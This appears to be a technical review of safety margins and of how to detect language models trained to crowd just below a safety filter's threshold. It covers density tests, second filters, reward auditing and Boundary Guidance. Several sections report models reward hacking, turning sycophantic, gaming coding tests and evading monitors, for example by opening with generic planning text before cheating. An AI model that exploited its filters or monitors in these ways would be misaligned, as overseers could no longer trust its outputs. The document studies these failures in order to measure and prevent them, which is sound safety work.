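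Gracia and colleagues also used a statistical test that doesn't require convexity. They fixed a list of 54 candidate controllers and planned 1,156 random experiments for each one they tested. With at most a one-in-a-million chance of error, a new run would then do worse than the controller's fifth-worst test run no more than 3% of the time. The number of experiments per controller grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a list ten times as long would need only about 100 more experiments per controller.

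The same test would work for a neural network that developers had finished training. If they then trained it against the test results, the guarantee would no longer apply.

### Margins that grow with the expected error

A fixed back-off has to cover the worst case, so it is wastefully large the rest of the time. Lyu and Liu (2026), in *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization*, calculate a separate margin for each moment of a car's journey. Many planners use a simple model in which the tyres never slip sideways. In a fast bend, a real car drifts outwards from the planned path. Lyu and Liu set the margin to

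a · v² · |κ|

where v is the speed, κ is the curvature of the path (one divided by the radius of the bend) and a is a constant that depends on the car and on how far ahead it plans. For plans 1.5 seconds long, they found that a = 0.404 was enough. At 15 m/s on a bend with a radius of 67 m, the margin is 1.36 m and the simulated car drifted 1.04 m. On a straight road the margin is zero. Planning twice as far ahead roughly tripled the drift.

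Lyu and Liu tested 20 combinations of speed and curvature. With no margin, the car drifted outwards every time, so it would always have left the lane if its path had been planned along the outer edge. A fixed margin of 1.94 m kept the car in the lane every time but was 1.19 m larger than necessary on average. The adaptive margin also kept it in the lane and was only 0.19 m larger than necessary on average, a reduction of 84%. They chose both margins to cover the largest drift in those same 20 cases, so the reduction in excess margin is more informative than the fact that the car never left the lane.

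The paper also gives a formula for *a* that requires no simulation, but the proof assumes an upper limit on the drift that the paper's own data contradict. At 12 m/s the assumed limit is zero, but the car drifted 0.42 m. The resulting value of *a*, 0.625, was still large enough in the speed test.

In a later test, the controller updated its plan every 50 milliseconds. The adaptive margin averaged 3.8 cm, 34% less than the fixed one. But the car also stayed in its lane with no margin, so this test provides little evidence about safety. The lane was wide, and the controller planned with the accurate model of the car, which removed most of the error the margin was meant to cover.

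Lyu and Liu warn that the formula becomes too optimistic when the tyres approach the limit of their grip. A margin based on a model of the error can fail when the model leaves out a cause of that error.

### Conformal margins

Conformal prediction sets a margin from measured errors without a theory of what causes them. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, apply it to robots whose dynamics are unknown. They draw 100 planning problems at random, each with its own obstacles, start and goal. For each problem, they run plans on the true system and record the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths.

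To get a 90% guarantee, the method uses the 91st smallest of the 100 distances as the margin. If a new problem comes from the same distribution, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 101, so the chance that it is no larger than the margin is at least 91/101, just over 90%. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal region by that margin. As long as the robot stays within the margin of its planned path, it avoids the real obstacles and reaches the real goal.

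The guarantee is an average over planning problems. If a fifth of the problems were hard, a robot that succeeded on every easy problem and half of the hard ones would meet it. The average also includes problems for which the planner finds no plan, so if the planner finds plans for only 80% of problems, up to 12.5% of those plans could fail without breaking the guarantee.

The proof also requires the largest error over every plan the planner would accept. Natraj and colleagues could run only ten plans per problem, so they approximated that maximum. An optimizer that searched harder than the planner used for calibration might find plans on which the model was much less accurate, and the margin would then be too small.

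In their experiments, the margins were more than large enough. On a simulated quadrotor, about 55% of plans made without a margin succeeded. With margins, about 80% succeeded when the guarantee was 30%, and 100% succeeded when it was 90%. Success was higher than guaranteed partly because a large error does no harm if it takes the robot away from obstacles. However, the planner found plans for fewer problems as the margins grew.

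### Adding a cost for getting close

Tightening can also happen during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) trains agents to maximize reward while keeping their average total cost under a limit. In one task, a simulated robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but incurs a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. In the two simplest test environments, the average cost settled almost exactly at the limit.

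Each training step changes the policy by at most a KL divergence of δ, which limits how far the new policy's cost can exceed the limit. The worst-case excess is

√(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount on future costs and ε measures how much one step under the new policy can change the expected future cost. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 1,400 times ε. Such a loose bound gives little protection in practice, and the algorithm also relies on approximations that can take the cost over the limit.

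Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. They train a model to predict the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state, and add this probability to the cost. If the limit is 10 and the added cost averages 2, the true cost can average at most 8. The added cost is high near unsafe states and almost zero elsewhere, so it discourages the agent from staying near the edge.

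The agents' true costs were already close to the limit without cost shaping, and adding it removed almost all of the remaining excess. But the safety margin that shaping adds depends on the learned model. If the model predicts no risk in a dangerous place, shaping adds no cost for going there.

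## How to tell whether outputs are gathering at the threshold

An evaluator testing a language model behind a safety filter has mostly filter scores to work with, whereas an engineer can measure how close a planned path comes to an obstacle. A cluster of scores just below τ may have existed before training, so most of the procedure below compares the trained generator with the base policy.

### Step 1: Record every score, before and after training

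The evaluator gives both generators the same prompts and sampling settings, and has the same filter score every output without blocking any. Released outputs alone aren't enough, because they all score below τ whatever the generator does. Log-odds are easier to work with than probabilities, which can bunch up near 0 and 1.

Suppose 120 of the trained generator's outputs score within half a unit below τ, and 40 score within half a unit above it. If each of these outputs were equally likely to fall on either side, we would expect 80 on each, with a standard deviation of √160/2, or about 6.3. The count below τ is 40 higher than expected, which gives a z-score of about 6.3, far more than chance would produce.

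But there is no reason to expect equal counts. Suppose a base policy's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 2 below τ. Their density falls steeply through τ, so even without any training on the filter's feedback, about 116 of every 160 outputs in the two bands land below τ and 44 above. Counts of 120 and 40 are close to that split and therefore unremarkable.

The evaluator should compare the trained generator's counts, 120 and 40, with those from the base policy. If the base policy gave 80 and 80, the change has a z-score of 4.6. If it gave 116 and 44, the z-score is 0.5.

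These calculations assume that the outputs are independent. If the 160 outputs were ten near-identical answers to each of 16 prompts, the evidence would be 12 prompts against 4, and the first z-score would drop from 6.3 to 2. Resampling whole prompts instead of single outputs gives a more accurate margin of error.

A higher ratio can mean that outputs piled up below τ or that outputs above it disappeared. To tell which, the evaluator can divide the trained generator's density by the base policy's in each band below τ. If training only removed blocked outputs, this density ratio is the same in every band. If a second goal pulled outputs upwards, the logarithm of the density ratio should rise linearly with slope a/β, according to the exponential formula given earlier. With a = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the density ratio grows about twelvefold with each half-unit step towards τ.

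This comparison works only within groups of similarly difficult prompts. For example, the base policy might average 2 units below τ on easy prompts and 2 above on hard ones. With an equal mix of the two, training that only removes the blocked outputs on each prompt would raise the share of all outputs within half a unit below τ from 3% to 39%. Users would see many more borderline answers, even though no second goal had pushed outputs toward the threshold.

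### Density tests at legal thresholds

Economists have a similar problem when they study rules with a cutoff. They often compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, which is misleading if people can choose their side. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, gives the example of a job training programme open only to people who earn less than a certain amount. Some people work part-time to qualify, so there are slightly more incomes than expected just under the limit and slightly fewer just over it.

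McCrary's test looks for a jump in the density at the cutoff:

1. Draw a histogram with narrow bars, none of which crosses the cutoff.
2. Fit a smooth line through the bars on each side separately, giving most weight to those nearest the cutoff.
3. Compare the heights of the two lines where they meet the cutoff.

If f₋ and f₊ are the heights just below and just above, n is the number of observations and h is the width of the window used on each side, then ln f₋ − ln f₊ has a standard error of roughly

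√( (24/5) · (1/f₋ + 1/f₊) / (n·h) )

For the 120 and 40 outputs, with h equal to half a unit and a flat density on each side, the log difference is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.40. That is 2.7 standard errors from zero, compared with 6.3 in the simple count. The test is less sensitive because it allows the density to slope.

McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. In popular elections to the US House of Representatives, where nobody can precisely control the total, the test found no jump at 50%. In the representatives' own roll-call votes, bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two. The smoothed estimate of this ratio was about 1.7, still 6.6 standard errors from no jump. Members can trade votes, and McCrary cites a theory that the bills most likely to reach a vote are those expected to pass narrowly.

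The test can miss crowding when a generator controls its scores imperfectly. In the earlier model, a generator whose scores scattered by 0.1 did best by aiming 0.30 below τ. Nearly all of its outputs would be close to the threshold, but their density would fall smoothly to almost nothing before reaching it, so the test would find no jump. Economists can usually tolerate this partial control because chance still decides who ends up on which side, but for an evaluator the crowding itself is the problem.

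Movements in opposite directions across the threshold can also cancel out. McCrary imagines teachers who fail some students who had just passed, because summer school would help them, and pass an equal number who had just failed. The density of scores stays smooth despite the manipulation. Similarly, training might push some answers below τ to avoid a block while a helpfulness reward pushes others above it.

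A bunching estimate is better at finding a spread-out heap. As *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* explains, the researcher leaves out a range around the threshold, fits a polynomial to the rest of the histogram and uses the curve to predict how many observations the omitted range would otherwise contain. The bunching is the number of observations in excess of that prediction. If the curve predicts 80 outputs in the band below τ and the evaluator finds 120, the excess is 40.

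The method assumes that people respond only near the threshold, but training can shift a generator's whole distribution, so the base policy's scores are a better baseline than a fitted curve. Even a correct count of the excess wouldn't directly measure the pressure that caused it. Blomquist and Newey (2017) show in *The bunching estimator cannot identify the taxable income elasticity* that bunching at a tax threshold doesn't reveal how strongly people respond to taxes unless the researcher knows the form of the distribution of preferences.

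The usual tests for gathering at a threshold can also perform poorly when the score takes only discrete values, according to a conference abstract, *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016). A filter with four severity levels, like Microsoft's, has no density near its threshold to examine, so the evaluator would need the underlying score.

### Step 2: Label outputs in each score band

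Step 1 measures distance from the filter's threshold, which may be far from the true boundary between safe and harmful outputs. To find out whether the passing outputs are safe, the evaluator sorts them into score bands, draws a random sample from each, and asks people or a stronger model to label the samples without knowing which generator produced them. If a larger share of outputs at the same score is harmful than before training, the filter's calibration no longer holds.

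With 200 labels per band from each generator, an increase from 10 unsafe outputs to 30 is about 3.3 standard errors. Rare harms need far more labels. If 300 sampled outputs are all safe, the rate of harm could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

Outputs far from τ need labels too, because they can include most of the unsafe ones. Suppose 95% of passing outputs are in the safest band and 1% of those are unsafe, while the other 5% are next to τ and 15% of those are unsafe. The safest band then contains more of the unsafe outputs (0.95% of all passing outputs, against 0.75% next to τ).

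Comparing the share of harmful outputs at each score before and after training misses one kind of failure completely. If the reward depends only on the filter's score, the exponential formula multiplies the probability of every output with a given score by the same factor, whether the output is safe or not. On a given prompt, the harmful share at each score therefore stays the same. In the earlier example of misread outputs that scored −10, every output at that score was unsafe both before and after training, but such outputs went from one in a million to most of the total. The evaluator has to look for score bands that were nearly empty before training and check what is in them now.

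The share of unsafe outputs within a band rises when another part of the reward favours them. If their extra usefulness multiplies their odds by e², or about 7.4, a band that was 1% unsafe becomes about 7% unsafe.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts genuine and exploitative responses among those that reward models scored above 0.85, where higher scores are better. In a test of sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, 32 responses were genuine and 74 exploited the reward model. The counts were 10 and 109 in a test of padding with unnecessary length, and 2 and 303 in a coding test. These results show that a high score can be poor evidence of a good response, but without matching counts from before training, they don't show how much training changed the mix.

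The labels have errors too. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that using language models to evaluate other models adds uncertainty unless someone checks the judgments against human judgments or results on the task itself. A judge could also miss the same kinds of harm as the filter, in which case the measured share of harmful outputs would look stable while the true share rose. Having people label a random sample from each band, including outputs the judge called safe, would help reveal this.

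### Step 3: Score the outputs with a second filter

Labels are expensive, so evaluators may also want to score outputs with a second filter that wasn't used in training. If the trained generator's outputs look much safer to the first filter than to the second, training may have exploited errors that only the first filter makes.

Renz and colleagues set up this kind of test in a 2019 study of programs that design drug molecules. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe and reproduce it. Renz and colleagues used data on three drug targets and split each dataset into two halves. They then trained three random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a molecule would be active against the target:

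- The optimization model learned from the first half, and the generator tried to maximize its score.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

A molecule's score was the share of trees that voted for it, from 0 to 1. As the generators searched, the optimization score kept rising while the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one model or its data, and recommended stopping the search once the control scores stopped rising.

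Langevin and colleagues then asked whether the gap had been there from the start. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added variants of those molecules to get smoother estimates, and scored them with all three models. None of these molecules came from a generator. Among those that the optimization model rated highest, its scores already differed from the data control's by about 0.3. For one target, EGFR, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the optimization model and below 0.2 on the data control.

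Some gap is inevitable because of the winner's curse, since a second scorer with independent errors won't repeat the first one's overestimates.

Langevin and colleagues therefore worked out what control scores to expect. They divided the optimization score into 25 bands and recorded the control scores of the set-aside molecules in each. For every generated molecule, they drew expected control scores from the matching band. The generated molecules' average control scores never fell below the range that held 95% of these expected scores, so the original disagreement between the two scores could explain the whole gap. This test is lenient, because an average can drop well before it leaves a range wide enough for 95% of individual molecules. The researchers accept that some exploitation may still have occurred.

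Their second experiment is more convincing. They prepared two tasks on which the three models agreed from the start, and the large gap didn't appear during optimization. But they also started the generators from the set-aside molecules, which may have helped prevent the gap.

An evaluator of safety filters can use this method by grouping outputs that got the same score from the first filter, then comparing the second filter's scores before and after training within each group. The method doesn't work for first-filter scores that only the trained generator gets, because the base policy has no outputs with those scores to compare.

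Later work on molecules also found large gaps. Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, optimized several properties at once, including activity against the target DRD2. The 500 best molecules had an average predicted activity of 0.93, but averaged only 0.50 when scored by a separate model that stood in for laboratory tests. When chemists reviewed high-scoring molecules and the researchers retrained the predictor on their answers, the average predicted activity fell to between 0.80 and 0.84. The separate model's average rose to 0.74 with one chemist's feedback but stayed at about 0.5 with the other two. The original gap of 0.43 can't be attributed entirely to the generator without the same comparison on ordinary molecules.

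Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, measured how similar each designed molecule was to the predictor's training data. When they ignored this similarity during the search, the predicted properties improved but the molecules became very different from the training data. An evaluator could likewise measure how similar a generator's outputs are to the filter's training data, though an output can be unlike that data and still be harmless.

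### When both filters make the same mistakes

Two filters can agree because they make the same mistake. In the molecule data, the gap between the optimization model and the data control grew with the optimization score, but the gap with the model control did not. A second model trained on the same data is therefore a weaker check than one trained on different data. Beigi and colleagues similarly say that looking for disagreement between reward models is ineffective against exploits that come from biases in shared training data.

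Checking with a model trained on different data may not be enough either. Even on the tasks where all three of Langevin and colleagues' models agreed, one generator produced molecules that no chemist would want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. All three models received the same simplified description of each molecule, and none had learned to judge whether it was a sensible drug. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* recommends checking with a different kind of method, such as a physical simulation. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be running hidden tests instead of asking another language model to read the code.

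The second filter's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to its usefulness here. It might catch 90% of all unsafe outputs but only 30% of those the first filter misses, and only the second figure matters for this check. Evaluators can estimate that figure from the first filter's known misses. They should repeat the estimate after training, since Wong and colleagues found that judges kept out of training lost accuracy too.

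Developers also have to keep the second filter out of training decisions. If they stop training when its scores peak, as Renz and colleagues suggested, or use it to choose the best of twenty saved versions, they are selecting for its mistakes as well. They would then need a third filter for the final measurement.

### Step 4: Keep the blocked proposals

A system that retries until an answer passes can release the same distribution of answers as one trained to pass every time, so only a record of the blocked attempts would distinguish them. If 2.3% of the base policy's attempts at a prompt pass, the retrying system needs about 44 attempts on average to release an answer, while the trained system needs one.

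For each request, the evaluator should keep every proposal, its score, the filter's decision and the number of retries. For an agent behind a shield, the log should contain both the proposed action and the one the shield executed, to show the size of each correction. Frequent small corrections suggest the agent is proposing actions right at the limit.

As with the monitors discussed earlier, fewer blocks can mean that the generator is producing fewer unsafe outputs or that the filter is missing more of them, so the evaluator also needs to measure how many known unsafe outputs the filter still catches after training. A more basic weakness of the log is that it identifies only the unsafe proposals the filter recognized, while those it missed are mixed in with the ordinary passes.

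### Adversarial reward auditing

Beigi and colleagues search for those misses deliberately. They train a language model, the Hacker, to find responses that a fixed reward model overrates, and a much smaller network, the Auditor, to recognize them. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations instead of its final score to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good. Its examples of good responses are ones that people preferred and that also did well on a separate measure for the task.

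One test used 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The reward model's scores were nearly the same for both groups, averaging 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The Auditor, which uses the reward model's activations, averaged 0.89 and 0.21. The activations therefore contained information about the exploits that the reward model's final score left out, and the same might be true of a safety filter.

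The researchers then multiplied each reward during training by the Auditor's estimate raised to a power, usually 2. At the average estimates above, a genuine response would keep 79% of its reward and an exploit would keep 4%. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
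| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Coding tasks gamed | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Coding tasks solved on unseen tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses, without using an Auditor, helped less. It left sycophancy at 43.1% and gaming at 32.3%.

The Auditor's accuracy is harder to establish because it seems to depend a good deal on the responses used to test it. Among high-reward responses, it wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of the genuine ones and missed 5% to 9% of the exploits. Elsewhere in the paper, it ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit only 82% of the time on average. Error rates as low as the first set would put that figure at 85% or more on every task, so the two sets of figures must come from different test responses.

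It is also less accurate on unfamiliar exploits. An Auditor trained on sycophancy ranked padded responses correctly about 75% of the time, but accuracy was only 55% to 62% for transfer between coding and the other two tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator who finds nothing with such a tool has mainly ruled out the kinds of exploit that the Hacker discovered.

Beigi and colleagues list other limits. The method requires a fixed reward model and access to its activations. It may also miss failures caused by the preference data, such as a harmful kind of answer that the labellers happened to like. Once developers use the Auditor to adjust rewards, it becomes part of training, so its verdicts are no longer an independent measurement. The sycophancy and coding results in the table are more trustworthy because they come from separate tests.

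## Ways to keep outputs away from the threshold and the filter reliable

A developer who finds outputs gathering just below τ can train the generator to keep its outputs away from it. Ball and Haupt proposed this method, called Boundary Guidance, in the same ICML 2026 paper in which they claim that training causes the crowding. Other remedies are to make the threshold stricter or less predictable, keep the filter accurate, or limit how much training can change the generator.

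### Rewarding distance from the threshold

Close to τ, a small error by the filter is enough to cause a miss or a false alarm. Ball and Haupt would rather have outputs that the filter can classify with confidence, even if some are clearly unsafe, because it can easily block those. Their reward is

R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t − 0.5|

Here u is a reward model's rating of the output's usefulness, t is the filter's estimated probability that the output is unsafe, and the threshold τ is 0.5. The second term is zero at the threshold and rises to 0.5 when t is 0 or 1. Because t is a probability, the term can't exceed 0.5, so an extreme filter error gains little over an ordinary safe answer.

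The justification is a short theorem about the whole system. Let U₀(t) be the average value of passing an output with score t, and U₁(t) the average value of blocking it. The theorem assumes that:

- U₀ never rises as the score rises
- U₁ never falls as the score rises
- τ is the score at which the two are equal

Below τ, these assumptions give

U₁(t) ≤ U₁(τ) = U₀(τ) ≤ U₀(t)

Passing is therefore at least as good as blocking, so the system's utility is U₀, which falls or stays level as the score approaches τ. The same argument applies in reverse to scores above τ, so no score gives a lower utility than τ.

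For example, suppose that passing a safe answer has a utility of 1, passing an unsafe one −2, blocking a safe one −1 and blocking an unsafe one 0. If t is the true probability of harm, the expected utility is U₀ = 1 − 3t for passing an answer and U₁ = t − 1 for blocking it. The system's utility is then 1 at t = 0, −0.5 at the threshold (t = 0.5) and 0 at t = 1.

The distance term gives clearly safe and clearly unsafe answers the same bonus, although in this example a clearly safe answer is worth 1 and a clearly unsafe one is worth nothing. On a prompt where most of the base policy's answers score above 0.5, the bonus could train the generator to give more harmful answers and leave the filter to block them. Like an agent that relies on its shield, such a generator would be dangerous without its filter.

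Ball and Haupt also give conditions under which the assumption about blocking holds. The probability of harm must never fall as the score rises, and blocking an unsafe output must be worth at least as much as blocking a safe one. Among outputs that are actually equally safe, the value of blocking must not fall as the score rises. The assumption about passing has mirror-image conditions, including that a safe answer can't become more useful as its score rises.

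Refusals are a problem for that last condition because they get some of the lowest scores but are often the least useful safe answers. A careful answer near τ could be worth more than a refusal far below it. Prompts where more detail makes an answer more useful but also raises the filter's risk estimate are a problem too. A second goal should pull outputs towards the threshold on these prompts, so the theorem is least likely to apply where crowding is most likely.

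The theorem also treats the generator as fixed, but training it on a usefulness rating that favours harmful answers would raise the share of outputs that are harmful at a given score.

### What the distance reward achieved

Ball and Haupt trained Gemma-2-9B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. The 7,880 training prompts consisted of 4,000 jailbreak attempts, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. Answers could be no longer than 96 tokens, so the training provides little evidence about harm that appears late in a long answer.

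Training moved the scores away from the threshold. On jailbreak prompts, 80% to 93% of answers, depending on the model, scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 before training, and 97% to 100% did afterwards. These figures combine very low and very high scores, so they don't show how many answers moved towards the unsafe end.

GPT-4.1 then rated the system's final outputs for harm, from 0 to 3, and for helpfulness, from 1 to 4. A blocked answer automatically received 0 for harm and 1 for helpfulness. The table lists the harm rating, then the helpfulness rating, for the original models and for three kinds of training.

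| Model | Original | Usefulness reward only | Distance reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 / 2.13 | 0.15 / 2.38 | 0.01 / 1.40 | 0.17 / 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 / 2.72 | 0.03 / 2.76 | 0.03 / 2.75 | 0.04 / 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 / 2.63 | 0.11 / 2.65 | 0.01 / 2.67 | 0.04 / 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 / 2.77 | 0.05 / 2.79 | 0.05 / 2.80 | 0.03 / 2.71 |

Boundary Guidance, in the last column, reduced harm in all four models. In Qwen2.5-7B, harm fell from 0.19 to 0.04 with almost no change in helpfulness. But training the same model on usefulness alone, with no feedback from the filter, reduced harm to 0.03. Adding the distance term to the usefulness reward reduced harm significantly only in Gemma, and it significantly reduced helpfulness in the smallest and largest Qwen models. So most of the improvement over the original models is weak evidence that distance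 from the threshold matters.

One possible reason is that the distance term can contribute at most 0.5, while the usefulness ratings have no such limit and Ball and Haupt did not rescale them. However, doubling the weight of the distance term made little difference for Qwen2.5-7B.

Distance alone worked about as well as usefulness alone on the two larger Qwen models and better on Gemma, so the filter's scores contained useful information. A simpler reward for low scores might have worked as well, but Ball and Haupt did not test one. They also trained each version only once, so small differences could be chance.

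The smallest model's near-zero harm came from refusing almost everything. Weaker filters had a similar but milder effect on Qwen2.5-7B. With ShieldGemma-2B as the filter, the distance reward cut harm from 0.46 to 0.11 but also helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10. With a 125-million-parameter filter, harm fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and helpfulness from 3.02 to 2.71. The method seems to need a fairly capable generator and filter.

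The averages also don't show a drop in helpfulness on plainly harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-14B trained with both rewards, helpfulness on these requests fell from 2.89 to 2.56, while harm fell from 0.33 to 0.07. Some loss may be unavoidable when a model stops helping with a harmful request, but whether the method appears to reduce helpfulness overall depends on a developer's mix of prompts.

The result also depends on the judge. Ball and Haupt had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the four models trained on distance alone. Its scores, like GPT-4.1's, showed less harm in all four, but they also showed helpfulness falling by 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Gemma, where GPT-4.1's scores had shown small gains. Only the largest model improved on both measures under both judges.

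### When a reward encourages clearly unsafe answers

Another of Ball and Haupt's experiments shows what can go wrong when training relies on the filter to catch clearly unsafe outputs. A second classifier judged whether each prompt was safe. The generator was rewarded for lower filter scores on prompts judged safe and for higher scores on prompts judged unsafe, on the theory that blatantly harmful answers are easier to block.

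The number of blocked answers rose from 33 to 305 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 88 to 360 for Qwen2.5-7B. But enough harmful answers still passed that the average harm rating rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for the 14B model and from 0.19 to 0.29 for the 7B model. In one answer that passed, the trained model agreed to help the user cheat on a maths exam, gave tips and then added that cheating is wrong. Helpfulness fell by more than 0.2 in every model.

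Boundary Guidance doesn't push the generator this strongly towards unsafe answers, because a safe answer can earn the same bonus. But a developer should still check whether the scores moved to the safe end or the unsafe end. Ball and Haupt report the number of blocked answers only for the prompt-dependent version, so it's unclear how much of the fall in harm in the main experiment came from safer answers and how much from more blocking.

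### The comparison that is missing

Ball and Haupt's claim about crowding remains an assumption, because none of their runs trains a generator only to pass the filter. To test it directly, one could train one copy of a model to pass the filter and another on distance, then compare both copies' filter scores with the base policy's.

In the nearest experiment, the pass/fail run in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the model ended up mostly refusing. Training had the same effect when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, raising refusals from 6.5% to 95.2%. The filter had three labels and only "safe" earned the reward, so "controversial" answers failed too, which made the training threshold stricter than the line between safe and unsafe. The report gives the share of safe answers but not how close their scores were to the limit, so the few answers that weren't refusals could have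 been anywhere below it.

A developer could easily overlook a collapse into refusals like the one in this run. The model's scores on maths, coding and science tests barely changed, because those tests contain nothing to refuse.

### Stricter thresholds

A developer can also lower τ, which is the filter's equivalent of constraint tightening. The best measurements of the drawbacks come from an older Redwood Research study, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built a system to continue short stories by one sentence without injuring any character. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier blocked any that it classified as injurious. If it blocked one, the system drew another, up to 100 times.

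To choose the threshold, they asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. They used the strictest threshold at which they could be confident that people would still prefer the filtered sentence at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no loss of quality. The thresholds were about 0.002, so the filter blocked any sentence whose chance of injury it estimated at more than about one in 500.

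Four versions of the classifier were tested on 100,033 story excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Each version missed two or three of these and raised false alarms on about a quarter of the rest. The version with the most training passed two injurious excerpts and about 73,700 harmless ones. Before filtering, about one excerpt in 41 was injurious. People preferred the filtered sentences between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time, so the strict threshold had almost no effect on quality.

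False alarms did little harm here because a story has many acceptable next sentences, so the system could draw another. But if a question has only one correct answer, a filter that wrongly blocks it leaves no good replacement. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their reliability to the strict thresholds and say that other open-ended tasks still need testing.

More importantly for crowding, the generator was not trained against the filter, so it could not learn the filter's mistakes. Each released sentence was a draw from the base policy conditioned on passing.

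In their experiments, contractors searched for the classifier's mistakes by trying to write injurious text that it scored below 0.05, a much looser limit than the final thresholds. With a tool that suggested word changes, they needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one, which had trained on earlier attacks. But both classifiers missed two injuries on the ordinary test set, so a test on ordinary outputs couldn't show which filter was more robust. A developer needs to know that before training a generator against a filter.

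In the simple models, a stricter threshold moves the cluster of outputs near it instead of dispersing them. For example, on the prompt where the base policy's scores average 2 below τ with a standard deviation of 1, almost all outputs pass, and the passing ones average 2.06 below τ. If the developer lowers τ by 2, only half pass, and the passing ones average 0.80 below the new threshold. These outputs are safer than before because they average 2.80 below the old threshold, but someone who measured only the distance to the current threshold would wrongly conclude that they had become less safe.

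A stricter threshold still passes an unsafe output that the filter rates as extremely safe. Wong and colleagues recommend sensitive thresholds for monitors used in training, even though these cause false alarms and increase the pressure to evade the monitor. None of these studies measured whether training a generator against a strict threshold leads to outputs that only just pass it.

### Keeping a filter out of training

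If the generator never receives feedback from a particular filter, training does not directly reward it for exploiting that filter's mistakes. Boundary Guidance instead trains the generator on the same filter that the finished system will use. Ball and Haupt leave open what would happen if the developer then deployed a different filter.

A separate check is valuable because the filter used in training can stop detecting a problem that is still there. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports runs in which a probe's score fell to its minimum while the model was still exploiting its reward in every run. Another monitor scored the beginning of a response, and models trained against it could satisfy it by opening with generic planning text and then cheating.

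Keeping a filter out of training gives only partial protection. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, judges that played no part in training also lost accuracy. When a judge's verdicts were part of the reward, the share of cheating responses with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. These additions made cheating look legitimate, and the training judge was slightly more likely to miss responses that contained them. The same text may well mislead other judges, but the correlations were very weak, so the additions can explain only a small part of the lost accuracy.

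The most useful held-out check would therefore use a different method from the training filter, not just come from another company. For code, it could run hidden tests, whose results a reassuring explanation can't change.

A more accurate judge isn't necessarily more robust. In an experiment Wang and colleagues describe, reward models that reason before scoring an answer did better on validation tasks than models that score directly, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a generator trained against them.

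A developer can also run the held-out filter alongside the first one in the finished system, though this can block more safe outputs. If each filter wrongly blocks 5% of safe outputs, the two together could block up to 10%.

### Retraining the filter on current outputs

Training moves a generator towards outputs that may be missing from the filter's training data. Developers can label some of those outputs and retrain the filter on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this approach over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current generator answered 1,000 prompts, and a large "gold" reward model judged the answers in place of humans. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on the gold model's preferences, then trained the 410-million-parameter generator against the smaller model.

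With one round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. Using all the labels collected so far worked best, but using only the latest ones also prevented the collapse, so fresh labels helped even without a larger training set.

The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every method. Restarting the generator from the base policy in each round was the most reliable, while a generator that continued from its previous version often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. A developer who retrains a filter after finding a problem should probably also retrain the generator from an earlier version.

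Retraining the filter corrects only the mistakes that someone finds. If the filter misses a kind of harmful output that makes up one in a million answers, a sample of 1,000 answers will almost certainly not contain it. If training the generator raises that share to 10%, a sample of the same size will contain about 100 examples. The developer therefore tends to discover the mistake only after the generator has learned to exploit it, and in the next round of training the generator can learn to exploit another.

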